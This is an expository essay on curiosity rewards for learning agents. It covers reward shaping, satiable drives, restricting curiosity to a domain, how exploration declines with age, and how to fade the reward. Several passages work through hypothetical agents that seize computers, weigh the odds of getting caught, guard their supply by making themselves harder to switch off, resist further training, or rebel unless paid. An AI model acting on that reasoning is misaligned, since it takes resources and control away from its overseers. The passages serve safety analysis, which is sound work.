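*Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, does limit the total. The designer chooses a number φ, called the *potential*, that measures how desirable the agent's situation is, and rewards the agent for changes in φ. Lidayan and colleagues let φ depend on everything the agent has observed, so that it can measure how much the agent has learned. The curiosity reward at each step is

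F = γ·φ(new history) − φ(old history)

where γ is the discount factor. If φ₀ is the potential at the start and φ₁, φ₂ and so on are its later values, the discounted rewards add up to

(γφ₁ − φ₀) + (γ²φ₂ − γφ₁) + (γ³φ₃ − γ²φ₂) + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. After k steps, only γᵏφₖ − φ₀ is left. If φ is bounded, γᵏφₖ shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches −φ₀. The agent can't change φ₀, so it gets the same total whatever it does.

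For example, let φ be 0 until the agent makes a certain discovery and 1 afterwards, with γ = 0.9. The agent gets 0.9 points for the discovery, then loses 0.1 points on every later step, because γφ − φ is 0.9 − 1. Discounted back to the moment of discovery, those losses total 0.9 points, so the agent gains nothing overall from the discovery.

A curiosity reward that cancels itself out can still prompt an untrained agent to act, because the agent notices the 0.9 points first and learns about the later costs only gradually. Once its estimates are accurate, it ranks its plans by task reward alone. This fits Byrnes's argument about beginners, since the curiosity affects an agent most early in its learning.

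Lidayan and colleagues proved that rewards of this form are the only extra rewards guaranteed not to change which way of learning is best. They tested this on a program that trains other programs to choose between two levers, one paying out 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, with ten pulls per learner. At first the learners switched levers too much, so the researchers added a reward based on how many times a learner had pulled the first lever that paid out. When they added this count directly to the reward, the learners stuck with that lever even when it was the bad one. The learners improved faster and still arrived at the best strategy when the researchers used the count as a potential instead.

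### Potentials that can only rise

Most agents train in episodes of limited length, which end before γᵏφₖ has shrunk to nothing, so the agent can increase this term by learning more during the episode. Lidayan and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, for potentials that are bounded and never decrease. They show that, for any margin, there is a point in training after which any policy that maximises the combined reward comes within that margin of the best possible task reward.

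This is because such a potential can rise only by a limited total amount. If φ starts at 0 and can't exceed 1, it can rise by 0.1 or more in at most ten episodes. Ignoring chance, in each of the other episodes the agent would give up less than 0.1 points of task reward for curiosity.

The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, the designers have to add the curiosity reward for the missing steps. The theorem also doesn't show how long the agent will take to reach the safe point.

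In Mountain Car, a standard test, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on one of the slopes. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to build momentum. Each step costs 1 point, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues tried three extra rewards, with ten runs of each:

| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| The car's distance from the bottom of the valley | It learned to avoid the flag and collect more of the extra reward |
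| Changes in a potential equal to that distance | It wasn't misled, but it learned no faster |
| Changes in a potential equal to the greatest distance so far (smoothed) | It learned to reach the flag sooner |

The potential based on current distance may have failed because the car loses reward whenever it rolls back, which it has to do to build momentum. With a potential based on the greatest distance so far, the car loses very little reward by rolling back, because that distance never falls.

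They also converted the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's prediction-error reward, which is vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem, into two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model on the agent's present situation, which makes unfamiliar places attractive. The agent earns reward when it goes to such a place but loses it when it leaves. The other is the best accuracy that the agent's world model has reached on a fixed set of examples, which watching static can't keep raising.

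Their test was a row of eight positions with a reward at the far end. At two positions near the start, the agent could "watch TV", which moved it at random between them. With a large enough weight on ordinary curiosity, the agent reliably learned to watch TV and earned almost no task reward. With the converted reward, it found the far end faster than an agent with no curiosity and kept returning to it. The test somewhat favored the method, because the researchers chose the fixed model's errors by hand and made them largest in the half of the row that contained the reward. But the potential based on accuracy also helped on its own.

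A cap can end exploration too early. If the agent can earn only 1 point from a building with a million rooms, each room is worth a millionth of a point on average, enough to do little more than break a tie. Lidayan and colleagues suggest periodically refreshing the fixed model and the examples to prevent stagnation. But each refresh lets the agent earn more, so repeated refreshes could remove the limit on its lifetime total.

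An agent with accurate estimates would adopt the cap, because it would understand that a discovery brings no net reward. An agent early in training might not, because it could learn to value discovery from the early rewards, then protect that desire from further training and never learn about the later penalties.

The theorem also protects only what the task reward measures. An agent that can turn a desert into a laboratory without losing any task reward might do so for a millionth of a point of curiosity reward. A cap keeps the curiosity reward small compared with the task reward, but even a small reward can lead the agent to do harm if nothing discourages it. Designers would still need to penalize the harm in the task reward or forbid it through separate safety constraints.

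### Curiosity that can be satisfied

Hunger gives way to other interests after a meal. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formula for rewards of this kind. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a level hᵢ and an ideal level hᵢ\*, the *set point*. The *drive* is the distance from all the set points together:

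D = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where n and m are fixed numbers that determine how steeply the drive rises. The reward for any event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Keramati and Gutkin's formula, written for food, water and warmth, also works for curiosity. Let h be the number of recent discoveries and the set point be 5. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the shortfall, so an agent that has discovered nothing starts with a drive of 25. Its first five discoveries earn 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 points. It would lose a point for a sixth, which would overshoot the set point. If old discoveries gradually stop counting, the agent becomes curious again.

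Other needs can also suppress curiosity. Suppose the same agent has a battery, and its curiosity is 3 below the set point. A discovery earns 5 points if the battery is full, but only 1.25 if the battery is 5 below its own set point. Keramati and Gutkin point out that animals behave like this, and that people don't play chess when they are hungry.

A satiable agent would also tend to avoid gambles. Two certain discoveries are worth 16 points to it, while a 50% chance of five discoveries is worth only 12.5. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to treat money and other resources this way, so that they would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. A misaligned but risk-averse AI might accept a modest payment instead of attempting a rebellion that would probably fail.

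### From acquiring to guarding

Satiation removes one motive for large projects. The agent that could double its daily discoveries by spending the first 100 of its 1,000 days seizing computers would do so if the chance of getting caught was below 44 per cent. But if its current one discovery a day already satisfied it fully, it would lose 100 days of satisfaction and gain nothing from the extra discoveries. It therefore wouldn't seize the computers even if it was certain not to get caught.

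Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that people will cut off its supply of discoveries immediately. If it does nothing, it can expect 500 satisfied days. If seizing the computers would secure its supply, it gets 900 satisfied days if it succeeds and none if it fails. The agent should go ahead if the chance of getting caught is below 44 per cent, the same threshold as before.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, maximising the satiable reward is the same as minimising the discounted distance from the set point over time. Unlike potential-based shaping, their formula does not multiply the new value by γ, so the rewards don't cancel. The agent in effect receives a penalty of (1 − γ)·D at every step, where D is its drive. With γ = 0.99, the agent with a drive of 25 loses 0.25 points a step until it learns something, so it has a lasting reason to reach the set point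 and stay there.

Animals defend their set points in advance. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a warning signal each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the injections lowered their temperature less and less. On the ninth day they got the signal without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had started to compensate. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same. A more capable agent could prepare for a shortage of discoveries by hoarding unsolved puzzles or making itself harder to switch off.

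The motive to guard a supply also weakens as the supply becomes safer. With a daily risk of one in a thousand, the chance of losing the supply within 1,000 days is 63 per cent. Cutting the risk to one in ten thousand lowers that chance to about 10 per cent, and another tenfold cut lowers it to 1 per cent. An agent would stop there if further protection required a lot of resources or was likely to provoke people, but it might continue if protection required few resources and it planned for a million years.

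Satiation also slows learning. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* argues that how much an animal learns from getting a nutrient should depend on its appetite for it. Likewise, a satisfied agent that happened to run a useful experiment would get no reward for it and would not learn to run more like it, although its world model could still record the result. Designers could at least remove the penalty for overshooting, so the agent wouldn't learn to avoid discoveries.

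The agent's learned goals would become satiable only if its value function depended on how satisfied the agent was. Keramati and Gutkin's agent learns separate values for different internal states, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* extends their theory to how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's needs. But some learned goals outlast the drives that produced them. For example, people want money partly because it buys food, but they still want it when they are full. Similarly, an agent that learned to value laboratories because they satisfied its curiosity might keep acquiring them after its curiosity was satisfied.

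### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes satisfying some unintended desires an AI already has. The paper isn't about curiosity, and its main example is an AI that wants high scores for its work, which developers could provide using almost no resources. It compares such desires to hunger, which good people feel, although most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

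Developers would find the right payment by experiment:

1. They give the AI a typical task and decide on a neutral outcome that it will get if they catch it undermining them.
2. They offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. The gamble gives it a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome.
3. They adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two.
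4. They then make that payment on every real task unless they catch the AI undermining their control. They can add a small bonus for good work.

If the AI had only easily satisfied desires, it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99 per cent of the probability it assigned to the developers continuing to satisfy them. That threshold would be about 89 per cent if the AI were 90 per cent confident that they would, and about 50 per cent if it were 50 per cent confident. The agent that feared losing its discoveries had the same difficulty, so developers would need to be believable as well as generous.

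Redwood Research also acknowledges that a satisfied AI might put in less effort. If a tenth of the AI's motivation were a desire for long-term power, satisfying the rest could leave it acting almost entirely on that desire. Finding out what an AI wants is also hard. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a $50 charity donation in one of two conversations and refused to choose in the other.

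Designers who install a curiosity drive would have an advantage in satisfying it, because they would know roughly what the agent wanted and could choose the set point themselves. But novelty is harder to supply than a high score, which can satisfy an AI every day, because a discovery doesn't stay new. The agent would need a steady supply of new puzzles that got harder as it learned. A daily ration of digits of π would take little computing at first, but each new digit takes more than the last, and the agent might tire of digits altogether if it wanted patterns. Redwood Research also lists desires about distant places or the far future as hard to satisfy, because developers can't control what happens there. A desire to know what is inside Jupiter would be one example.

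### Curiosity about chosen subjects

A domain restriction changes what counts as new. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi with a penalty for surprise. If the penalty includes the advertisements in Times Square, the taxi will take needless detours around the square, so they suggest counting only surprises about things that could cause accidents, such as the positions of other vehicles. A curiosity reward can use the same trick. The count bonus becomes

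i = β/√N(c)

where c lists only the features the designer has chosen, and N(c) is the number of times the agent has met that combination of features. If c lists the chemicals in a room, changing the channel on a television there doesn't change c. After 10,000 steps in the room, the bonus is a hundredth of what it was at first, however many different pictures the screen has shown. Noise within the domain still gets through, though, so a broken chemical sensor with random readings would work as a new noisy television.

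Writing down useful features for a large world is difficult. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, point out that even an agent that counts novelty in terms of verbal descriptions might spend its time trying every arrangement of the furniture in a house. Their method, ELLM, uses a language model to suggest what is worth trying:

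1. A program describes the agent's situation in words.
2. The language model suggests several goals, such as chopping down a nearby tree.
3. The program removes any goal that the agent has already achieved in this episode.
4. The agent acts, and the program describes what happened.
5. A second model turns the description and each goal into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. If the best match is above a threshold, the agent receives that similarity as its reward.

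Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft, to which they added pointless actions such as trying to eat a zombie. Of the language model's suggestions, 64.9 per cent were sensible and achievable at that moment. Another 13.6 per cent didn't fit the situation, 16.4 per cent went against common sense, and about 5 per cent, such as building a house, were impossible in the game. They report that agents trained this way tried more of the things a person would think of, and usually did as well as or better than other agents on later tasks.

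OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains an agent on tasks that the agent is getting better at and that a language model judges interesting.

These methods let an agent borrow human ideas about what is worth doing. That would keep it away from Rule 110, but might also keep it from discoveries that would seem pointless to people. A goal that seems sensible to people isn't always safe, since people have written a great deal about how to make poisons. An agent trained on these rewards could also come to desire the suggested activities themselves, and go on chopping down trees after it had learned everything it could from doing so.

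*LLM-Explorer* (2025) guides an agent's exploration without adding a new reward. One language model reads records of the agent's recent actions and rewards, summarises its learning progress, and recommends ways to explore. A second model turns this advice into probabilities that guide how the agent explores over the next several episodes. Because the agent isn't directly rewarded for finding anything, it is less likely to learn to value discovery for its own sake.

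### A drive to pay attention to people

Byrnes suggests that a young AGI may need a drive to attend to people, language and technology. Such a drive is closer to a bonus than a restriction. It might still reward the agent for studying clouds, though less than for attending to speech, whereas a strict domain restriction would give no reward for clouds. Byrnes thinks the drive could be simple to build, because it would only require a program that recognises human language in sound with reasonable accuracy. He adds that the agent might need it only early in training.

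An agent like this would be more useful than one that studied Rule 110, since it would learn what people say and make. But an agent can be very interested in people without caring about them, like the AI that wanted to see how Byrnes would behave in a burning house. If designers direct an agent's curiosity at people without giving it a reason to care about them, it may be more likely to experiment on them. The agent might also learn to desire whatever the recogniser accepts, in which case a loudspeaker would satisfy it as well as a person would.

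### An agent curious only about chemistry

Chemistry looks like a safe subject, because an agent that earned curiosity reward only for new facts about chemical reactions would have no reason to start a war to see how it ended or to compute digits of π for their own sake.

An agent curious only about chemistry would still seek laboratories, raw materials, electricity and computers. The subject is also too large to finish. A shelf of 1,000 substances allows 499,500 different pairs and about 166 million mixtures of three. Testing one of the three-part mixtures every minute would take 316 years, so the agent would have good reason to build more laboratories. Restricting the subject doesn't weaken that motive, though a cap on the reward or a daily set point could.

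The agent might also want human subjects, because people's bodies are full of chemical reactions and giving someone an untested drug would produce facts that no experiment in a flask could. The designers could exclude reactions in the human body from the reward. The agent would then not be curious about what its chemicals did to people, but curiosity would also give it no reason to check whether its waste was poisoning a river. It could still study psychology or law if that helped it get a laboratory.

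This ability to learn other subjects as a means makes the restriction a fairly small handicap for a mature agent, which will learn mathematics and glass-blowing when its chemistry requires them. The handicap is much larger for a beginner, which has to learn to see, move its arm and open a bottle before it can mix anything. Like the robot in the corridor with only a point at the far end, it earns no reward for these early steps. Designers could start it with broad curiosity and narrow the domain later, but by then it might already have learned to value discovery in general.

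An agent rewarded only for chemistry might still not learn to want chemistry alone. If the agent from the hallway earned 1 point only for rooms that were both unfamiliar and full of chemicals, the two features would share the credit, as "unfamiliar" and "library" did, and the agent would also value unfamiliar bedrooms. Visits to unfamiliar rooms without chemicals would lower that value, because they earn no reward. But even if the agent trained on an equal mix of all four kinds of room, the weight on each feature would settle near one third, so it would still want to look into unfamiliar bedrooms. Separate weights for the two features can't express that both have to be present. To learn the restriction properly, the agent would need a single concept of new chemistry.

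## How exploration declines with age in people and animals

People's curiosity is generally broad in childhood and narrows as they grow up. Children between three and four ask more than 100 questions an hour to get information, according to a count cited in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*. If people learn well partly because they explore less with age, designers might do the same for an agent by reducing its curiosity as it matures.

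### A protected childhood

Human childhood is unusually long and energy-intensive. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik (2020) points out that chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, while children in foraging societies take until at least 15. A four-year-old's brain uses more than 60 per cent of the calories the child burns at rest, compared with about 20 per cent for an adult's.

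Gopnik argues that childhood justifies the resources it requires because the child, whose survival other people take care of, is free to explore and the adult later exploits what the child learned. Honeybees divide exploring and exploiting between individuals, with scouts looking for food and workers collecting it. An advantage of dividing them by age is that the individual who makes the effort to learn also benefits. Chickens, by contrast, hatch with well-developed but narrow abilities and mature quickly, which Gopnik expects to work best in predictable surroundings.

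She gives two reasons why a learner should explore less over time. It already knows more, and it has less time left to use what it finds. Her example is the choice between a favourite restaurant and an unfamiliar one. Suppose the favourite is worth 7 points a visit, and the new place has a one in five chance of being worth 9 and is otherwise worth 5. Trying the new place loses 1.2 points on average that evening and gains 0.4 points on average at each later visit, so it makes sense only for someone who will eat out more than three times afterwards. If the diner had already found a favourite worth 8.5, trying the new place would make sense only with more than 27 later visits.

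The diner, like the caterpillar deciding whether to visit the bush, can make this choice without curiosity. So a decline in exploration with age doesn't by itself show that curiosity has weakened.

Gopnik's account of why childhood evolved is also hard to test. She acknowledges that a long childhood might be a by-product of a larger brain, which may take longer to grow.

### Simulated annealing

Gopnik and others compare growing up to *simulated annealing*, a method of searching for good solutions that takes its name from heating a metal and letting it cool. The search holds one solution at a time and repeatedly considers a neighbouring one. If the neighbour is better, the search moves to it. If the neighbour is worse by an amount Δ, the search still moves to it with probability

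exp(−Δ/T)

where T is the *temperature*, which starts high and falls as the search goes on.

Suppose a machine has three settings in a row, which score 6, 4 and 10. The search starts at the 6 and can move only one setting at a time, so it has to pass through the 4 to reach the 10. At a temperature of 4, the search accepts the first step, which lowers the score by 2, with probability exp(−2/4), or 61 per cent. At a temperature of 0.25, the probability is exp(−2/0.25), or about one in 3,000. A search that starts at the lower temperature will probably stay at the 6 for a long time. The 6 is a *local optimum*, a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

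At a high temperature, a search easily leaves poor solutions but doesn't stay at good ones. At a temperature of 4, it would in the long run spend 63 per cent of its time at the solution scoring 10, 23 per cent at the 6 and 14 per cent at the 4. If the temperature then dropped straight to zero, the search would end up at the 6 about 30 per cent of the time. If it first spent long enough at a temperature of 1, that would fall to about 2 per cent. At that temperature, it still accepts the step down from the 6 about one time in seven, but the step down from the 10 only about one time in 400. Slow cooling therefore gives the search time to leave poor solutions at temperatures where it rarely leaves good ones.

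This method doesn't reward novelty. A hot search is more like an agent that often acts at random than one that seeks out what it doesn't know. So people could "cool" with age by becoming less random without becoming less curious.

### Three changes during childhood

Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023) separated these possibilities in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* by analysing the choices of 281 people aged 5 to 55 in a simple game. Each round had a grid of 64 tiles with hidden rewards, and tiles close together had similar rewards. Participants had 25 choices, and could use each one to try a new tile or return to an old one.

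The model that best predicted their choices gives each tile a value of

q = m + β·√v

where m is the reward the participant expects from the tile, v is their uncertainty about it, and β is how strongly uncertainty attracts them. For example, take a familiar tile worth 20 and an unfamiliar one with an expected reward of 15 and a √v of 8. If β is 0.5, the unfamiliar tile is worth 19 and the familiar one wins. If β is 1, the unfamiliar tile is worth 23 and the participant is more likely to try it.

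The model has two other adjustable numbers. One, τ, sets how often a participant chooses at random instead of taking the tile with the highest value. The other, λ, sets how far a reward on one tile changes what they expect from the tiles around it. All three numbers changed quickly in childhood and then levelled off:

| What changes | Direction | Levels off at about | Estimated change from age 5 |
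|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (τ) | Falls | 8 | To a fifth |
| Exploration aimed at uncertainty (β) | Falls | 9 | To a fifth |
| Breadth of generalisation (λ) | Rises | 13 | By 85 per cent |

The last column is calculated from the yearly rates that Giron and colleagues fitted on a logarithmic scale, assuming the logarithms are natural. The age for generalisation is the least certain and could be anywhere from 8 to 20.

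Every round had a new grid and the same number of choices, so older participants didn't know more about particular tiles or have less time to use what they found. The fall in β therefore suggests that uncertainty itself becomes less attractive during childhood, although older participants may have known more about games in general. The attraction doesn't disappear, since a version of the model with β set to zero predicted choices less accurately in every age group.

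The youngest children's exploration gained them little in this game. Five- and six-year-olds chose the same tile again about as rarely as someone choosing at random would, and their average reward fell towards the end of each round. Older participants tried fewer different tiles but found better ones.

Giron and colleagues also tested the comparison with annealing. They estimated how well a player would score with each of a million combinations of the three numbers. They then ran simulated annealing and a similar search method, starting from the youngest children's values. Neither found combinations reliably better than those of adults aged 25 to 55. The two schedules that cooled quickly at first generally did better than the one that cooled at a steady rate. After 100 of the 1,500 steps, the quick schedules had lowered the temperature from about 1 to about 0.01, while the steady one was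 still at 0.93. Slow cooling is safer with unlimited time, but when the number of steps is fixed, it can use too many of them at high temperatures.

The study compared different people at each age instead of following the same people as they aged. It included nobody over 55 and at most 50 people aged 25 to 55. The model predicted the youngest children's behaviour least accurately, so some of the behaviour it classifies as random may come from strategies it doesn't include.

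### When children learn more than adults

Adults generalise more than children, which helped in Giron and colleagues' game because neighbouring tiles really were similar. In other tasks it is a disadvantage. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) used blocks that were spotted or striped, in black or white. Players placed blocks on a machine, gaining points for three of the four kinds and losing points for the fourth, such as white striped blocks. Adults who lost points on a white striped block often decided that all striped blocks were bad and stopped trying them, so they never found out that black striped blocks were good.

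Children aged four to seven kept trying the blocks and learned the rule better than adults did. Like the adults, they expected a block similar to a costly one to be costly too, but they were more willing to try it anyway, so greater optimism doesn't explain why they kept exploring. When the researchers gave each group the kind of evidence the other had collected, adults learned like children and children learned like adults.

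Liquin and Gopnik conclude that the difference between children and adults is more likely in motivation than in reasoning. Their result is better evidence for a stronger drive in children than a count of how much they explore, because the children expected to give something up for the information. But the children might have been acting as if they had longer to benefit from it. They also used what they learned less efficiently than adults did.

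Children may also search more widely among explanations. Gopnik describes experiments with a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts the right blocks on it. Participants first saw evidence either that single blocks worked or that only combinations did. They then had to light up the box using new blocks that fitted either rule. Children and adults did equally well when single blocks worked, but children did much better when the less likely rule was correct and only combinations worked. The result held for low-income children and adults in Peru.

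This flexibility doesn't decline steadily in every domain. In tasks about why people behave as they do, *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history* (2017) reports that preschoolers and adolescents were more willing to adopt an unusual explanation than six-year-olds or adults. In annealing, raising the temperature again late in a search is called *re-heating*, and Giron and colleagues suggest that adolescence may involve something similar for social learning.

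Researchers also disagree about whether younger children explore more broadly than older ones. *The elaboration of exploratory play* measures how varied children's play is, from toddlers to adolescents, by how short a compression program can make a description of what they did. If a child presses the same button 20 times, the description is very short. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* reports that some research has found that older children explore physical objects more broadly, while younger ones tend to repeat themselves.

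Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* notes that children seem more flexible when they have no prior knowledge or explicit rules. In one puzzle-box study, children aged 7 to 11 came up with fewer new solutions if they had first watched a demonstration. The experiments in *What's in the Box?* found that preschoolers explore selectively, considering what an unknown option might be worth and whether looking will teach them anything.

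### Young and old animals

In most species Gopnik reviews, young animals are also more exploratory than adults. Young capuchin monkeys are more likely to invent new behaviours, and young mice and great tits are better at reversing a rule they have learned. When researchers gave wild spotted hyenas a puzzle box, juveniles worked on it longer and tried more varied actions at first.

The juvenile hyenas were also less afraid of the box, so the adults may have been just as curious but more cautious. Experience could explain some of the other differences, because an adult has had longer to learn that most new objects are useless or dangerous. Gopnik gives no figures for these findings, so they show only the direction of the change.

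A laboratory experiment with rats separates curiosity from caution somewhat better. Adult rats avoided a signal that preceded an electric shock and preferred an uninformative signal. Young rats did the reverse, especially when their mother was present. Researchers have since found a similar effect of a parent's presence in preschool children. Exploration therefore seems to depend partly on who else is present, as well as on age.

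### Curiosity in later life

In *Curiosity across the adult lifespan*, Whatley, Murayama and colleagues (2025) studied 1,218 Americans aged 20 to 84 to test whether curiosity simply declines with age. They measured general curiosity using a questionnaire with statements such as "I enjoy exploring new ideas". They also showed each participant 63 trivia questions and asked how curious they were to know each answer.

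Older participants had less general curiosity (a correlation of −0.18 with age) but more curiosity about the trivia questions (0.16). Both effects are small. Compared with people 50 years younger, older participants scored about 0.3 points lower on general curiosity, on a scale from 1 to 4, and about 1 point higher on curiosity about the questions, on a scale from 1 to 10. Curiosity about the questions seemed to be lowest in middle age, although the researchers had not planned to test for that.

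*Curiosity in younger and older adults* (Hirsch, Fisher and Cyr, 2026) compared 80 people with an average age of 20 to 80 with an average age of 71. It found a stronger rise in curiosity about trivia, which correlated with age at 0.42. On a questionnaire about general curiosity, older people scored slightly higher for enjoying new knowledge but clearly lower for being bothered by unanswered questions. The older group averaged almost three more years of education, which may explain some of the difference.

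General curiosity may fall with age because people with fewer years ahead of them put less effort into learning things that take a long time to become useful. Whatley and colleagues suggest that curiosity about particular questions rises because older people know more, and so can connect a question to something they already understand. The evidence for this is mixed. Older participants guessed more answers correctly than younger ones in Hirsch and colleagues' study, but fewer in Whatley and colleagues' study.

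Rating one's curiosity about a trivia question is also very different from choosing to explore. Liquin and Gopnik cite other studies in which exploration did decline in old age. Both findings may hold if curiosity becomes more selective. Whatley and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which older adults preferred to learn more about one topic, while younger adults preferred to move on to new ones. That looks more like curiosity narrowing to certain subjects than weakening in general.

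### What the comparison offers designers

The human pattern doesn't transfer directly to machines, because childhood makes exploration safe in ways that AI training may not. A parent can stop a toddler from running into the road, and a toddler is too weak to do much damage to anyone else. With a powerful AI, the people around it would need protection as much as the AI would. Children explore most when they are least able to act on what they find, but an AI could become highly capable while its curiosity was still strong, unless its designers deliberately made curiosity decline as capability grew.

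The two reasons Gopnik gives for exploring less also apply differently to AI agents. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* points out that networks that share experience don't have individual lifetimes in which their learning has to be useful. A discovery may stay useful for as long as anyone runs copies of the network, so such an agent has less reason to stop exploring as it ages. But an agent that its developers plan to replace next month has a strong reason to stop, even if it is new.

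The argument from accumulated knowledge applies better to AI agents, but it doesn't necessarily justify a schedule. Most curiosity rewards for learning already shrink as the agent learns. A count bonus falls to a tenth of its initial value by the hundredth visit. If the designers had also cut the weight on curiosity to a fifth by then, as seems to happen in children, the weighted bonus would be a fiftieth of its initial value. A schedule taken from children's behaviour could therefore cut exploration much more than its designers intended.

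It still makes sense for an agent to explore broadly at first and narrow down later, because a beginner has the most to learn and the least to lose by abandoning its current plans. The narrowing can happen early, since most of the measured change in people is over by about age 13, and exploration need not fall to zero. The schedule should depend on what the agent has learned rather than how long it has been running. The evidence from adolescents suggests that an agent that is expert in one subject may still need to explore broadly in another.

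Designers would also have to decide which quantity to change. Reducing randomness makes an agent more predictable without changing its goals, and broadening generalisation makes it rely more on its existing beliefs. Of the three, only lowering the weight on uncertainty resembles cutting the curiosity reward. The effect of the young rats' mothers suggests that designers could also let an agent be more curious under close supervision than when it acts alone.

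The evidence from people is weakest on whether exploring less with age would make an agent safer. Adults explore less than children but can do far more harm, because they are more capable and pursue their goals more effectively.

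## Removing the curiosity reward, and what the agent keeps afterwards

Children's curiosity narrows without anyone deciding that it should, but an AGI's programmers write its reward function and could delete the part that rewards discovery. Byrnes thinks that an AGI needs a curiosity drive early in training, but that its programmers can probably turn it off once the agent has learned to look for information as a means to its other goals.

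The proposal assumes three things:

1. The programmers can tell when the agent is ready. Byrnes expects this to require some understanding of its own thinking, so that it can notice when it is failing to look into something important.
2. They can still change the reward function. That is easy during a training run in a laboratory, but may be impossible for a copy running on someone else's computers.
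3. The agent lets them do it.

Deleting the curiosity reward changes only what the agent receives from then on. The agent chooses plans with its value function, which still contains everything it learned while the reward was there.

### Fading the reward during training

Machine-learning researchers have been reducing curiosity for years, usually by lowering β, the weight on the curiosity reward, as training goes on. *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) lowers it to zero, so that the agent explores early and focuses on performance later. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a permanent curiosity reward changes the task and may leave the agent with a policy that isn't the best one for the original task.

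Other schedules stop short of zero. *CURIO* (2026), a method for open-ended discovery, multiplies the starting weight by

max(α, ½[1 + cos(πτ/E)])

where τ counts the rounds of training so far, E is the total number of rounds, and α is a floor above zero. With a floor of 0.1, the weight would stop falling about 80 per cent of the way through training and stay at a tenth of its starting value.

The curiosity reward can decline too quickly or too slowly. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) compared decay rates in a 12-room maze. At one rate, the curiosity reward had almost disappeared before the agent found any goal, and the agent sometimes failed to learn anything useful. At half that rate, the reward was still large late in training and distracted the agent from the task.

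Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, compared a fixed weight on the curiosity reward with two kinds of decay. The first follows a schedule. With their settings, the weight is about 70 per cent of its starting value halfway through training, about 9 per cent at the three-quarter mark, and 1 per cent at the end. The second is adaptive. It multiplies the weight by the curiosity reward from the latest stretch of play divided by the average from all earlier stretches, and caps the result at the starting weight.

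They tested these on grid puzzles with doors, keys and boxes. The table shows how many million training steps agents needed to reach the best possible score, averaged over three runs. RIDE is a curiosity reward for actions that change the agent's surroundings.

| Reward and puzzle | Fixed weight | Scheduled decay | Adaptive decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts, locked room | Over 30 | 22.9 | Over 30 |
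| RND, locked room | 10.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| RIDE, seven small rooms | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| RIDE, seven large rooms | 4.0 | 3.7 | Over 30 |
| RIDE, maze with hidden keys | 30.9 | 29.3 | 27.7 |

Decay usually helped, but it doubled the training RIDE needed in the small rooms, and the adaptive version failed completely in the large ones. Andres and colleagues suspect that very high curiosity rewards at the start distorted the average. When they averaged over only the latest 1,000 stretches of play, the agent solved the large rooms in 3.9 million steps.

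Some methods adjust the weight based on the agent's task performance. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) reports that RND substantially raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge but substantially lowered them in James Bond, another Atari game. The paper's method, which reduces the influence of curiosity when it isn't increasing task reward, matched the better of the agents with and without RND in each game. Ziki's small network, which also beat fixed weights, sets the weight with a function that can approach zero but never reach it.

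Recent evidence also supports the other half of Byrnes's proposal, that an agent needs curiosity at the start. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), agents faced a penalty as well as a reward for reaching a goal. No agent reached the goal in 20 million steps without a curiosity bonus, but agents with one reached it within the first few thousand. One of the two bonuses tested was only about 0.3 times the size of the penalty, so the agents weren't exploring simply because the bonus outweighed the penalty.

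### Learning to act with and without curiosity

Never Give Up, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, has a curiosity reward that doesn't run out. The agent earns this reward for reaching screens unlike those it has already seen in the current game, and its memory of those screens is wiped when a new game begins. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Never Give Up* that the resulting behaviour is built into the value function and "cannot be easily turned off".

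They therefore trained one network to estimate values for 32 different weights on curiosity at once, from 0 to 0.3. To turn curiosity off, they had the network act on its estimates for a weight of 0. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent with a single curious policy averaged −9.4. The zero-curiosity policy averaged 19.6, above the human benchmark of 14.6.

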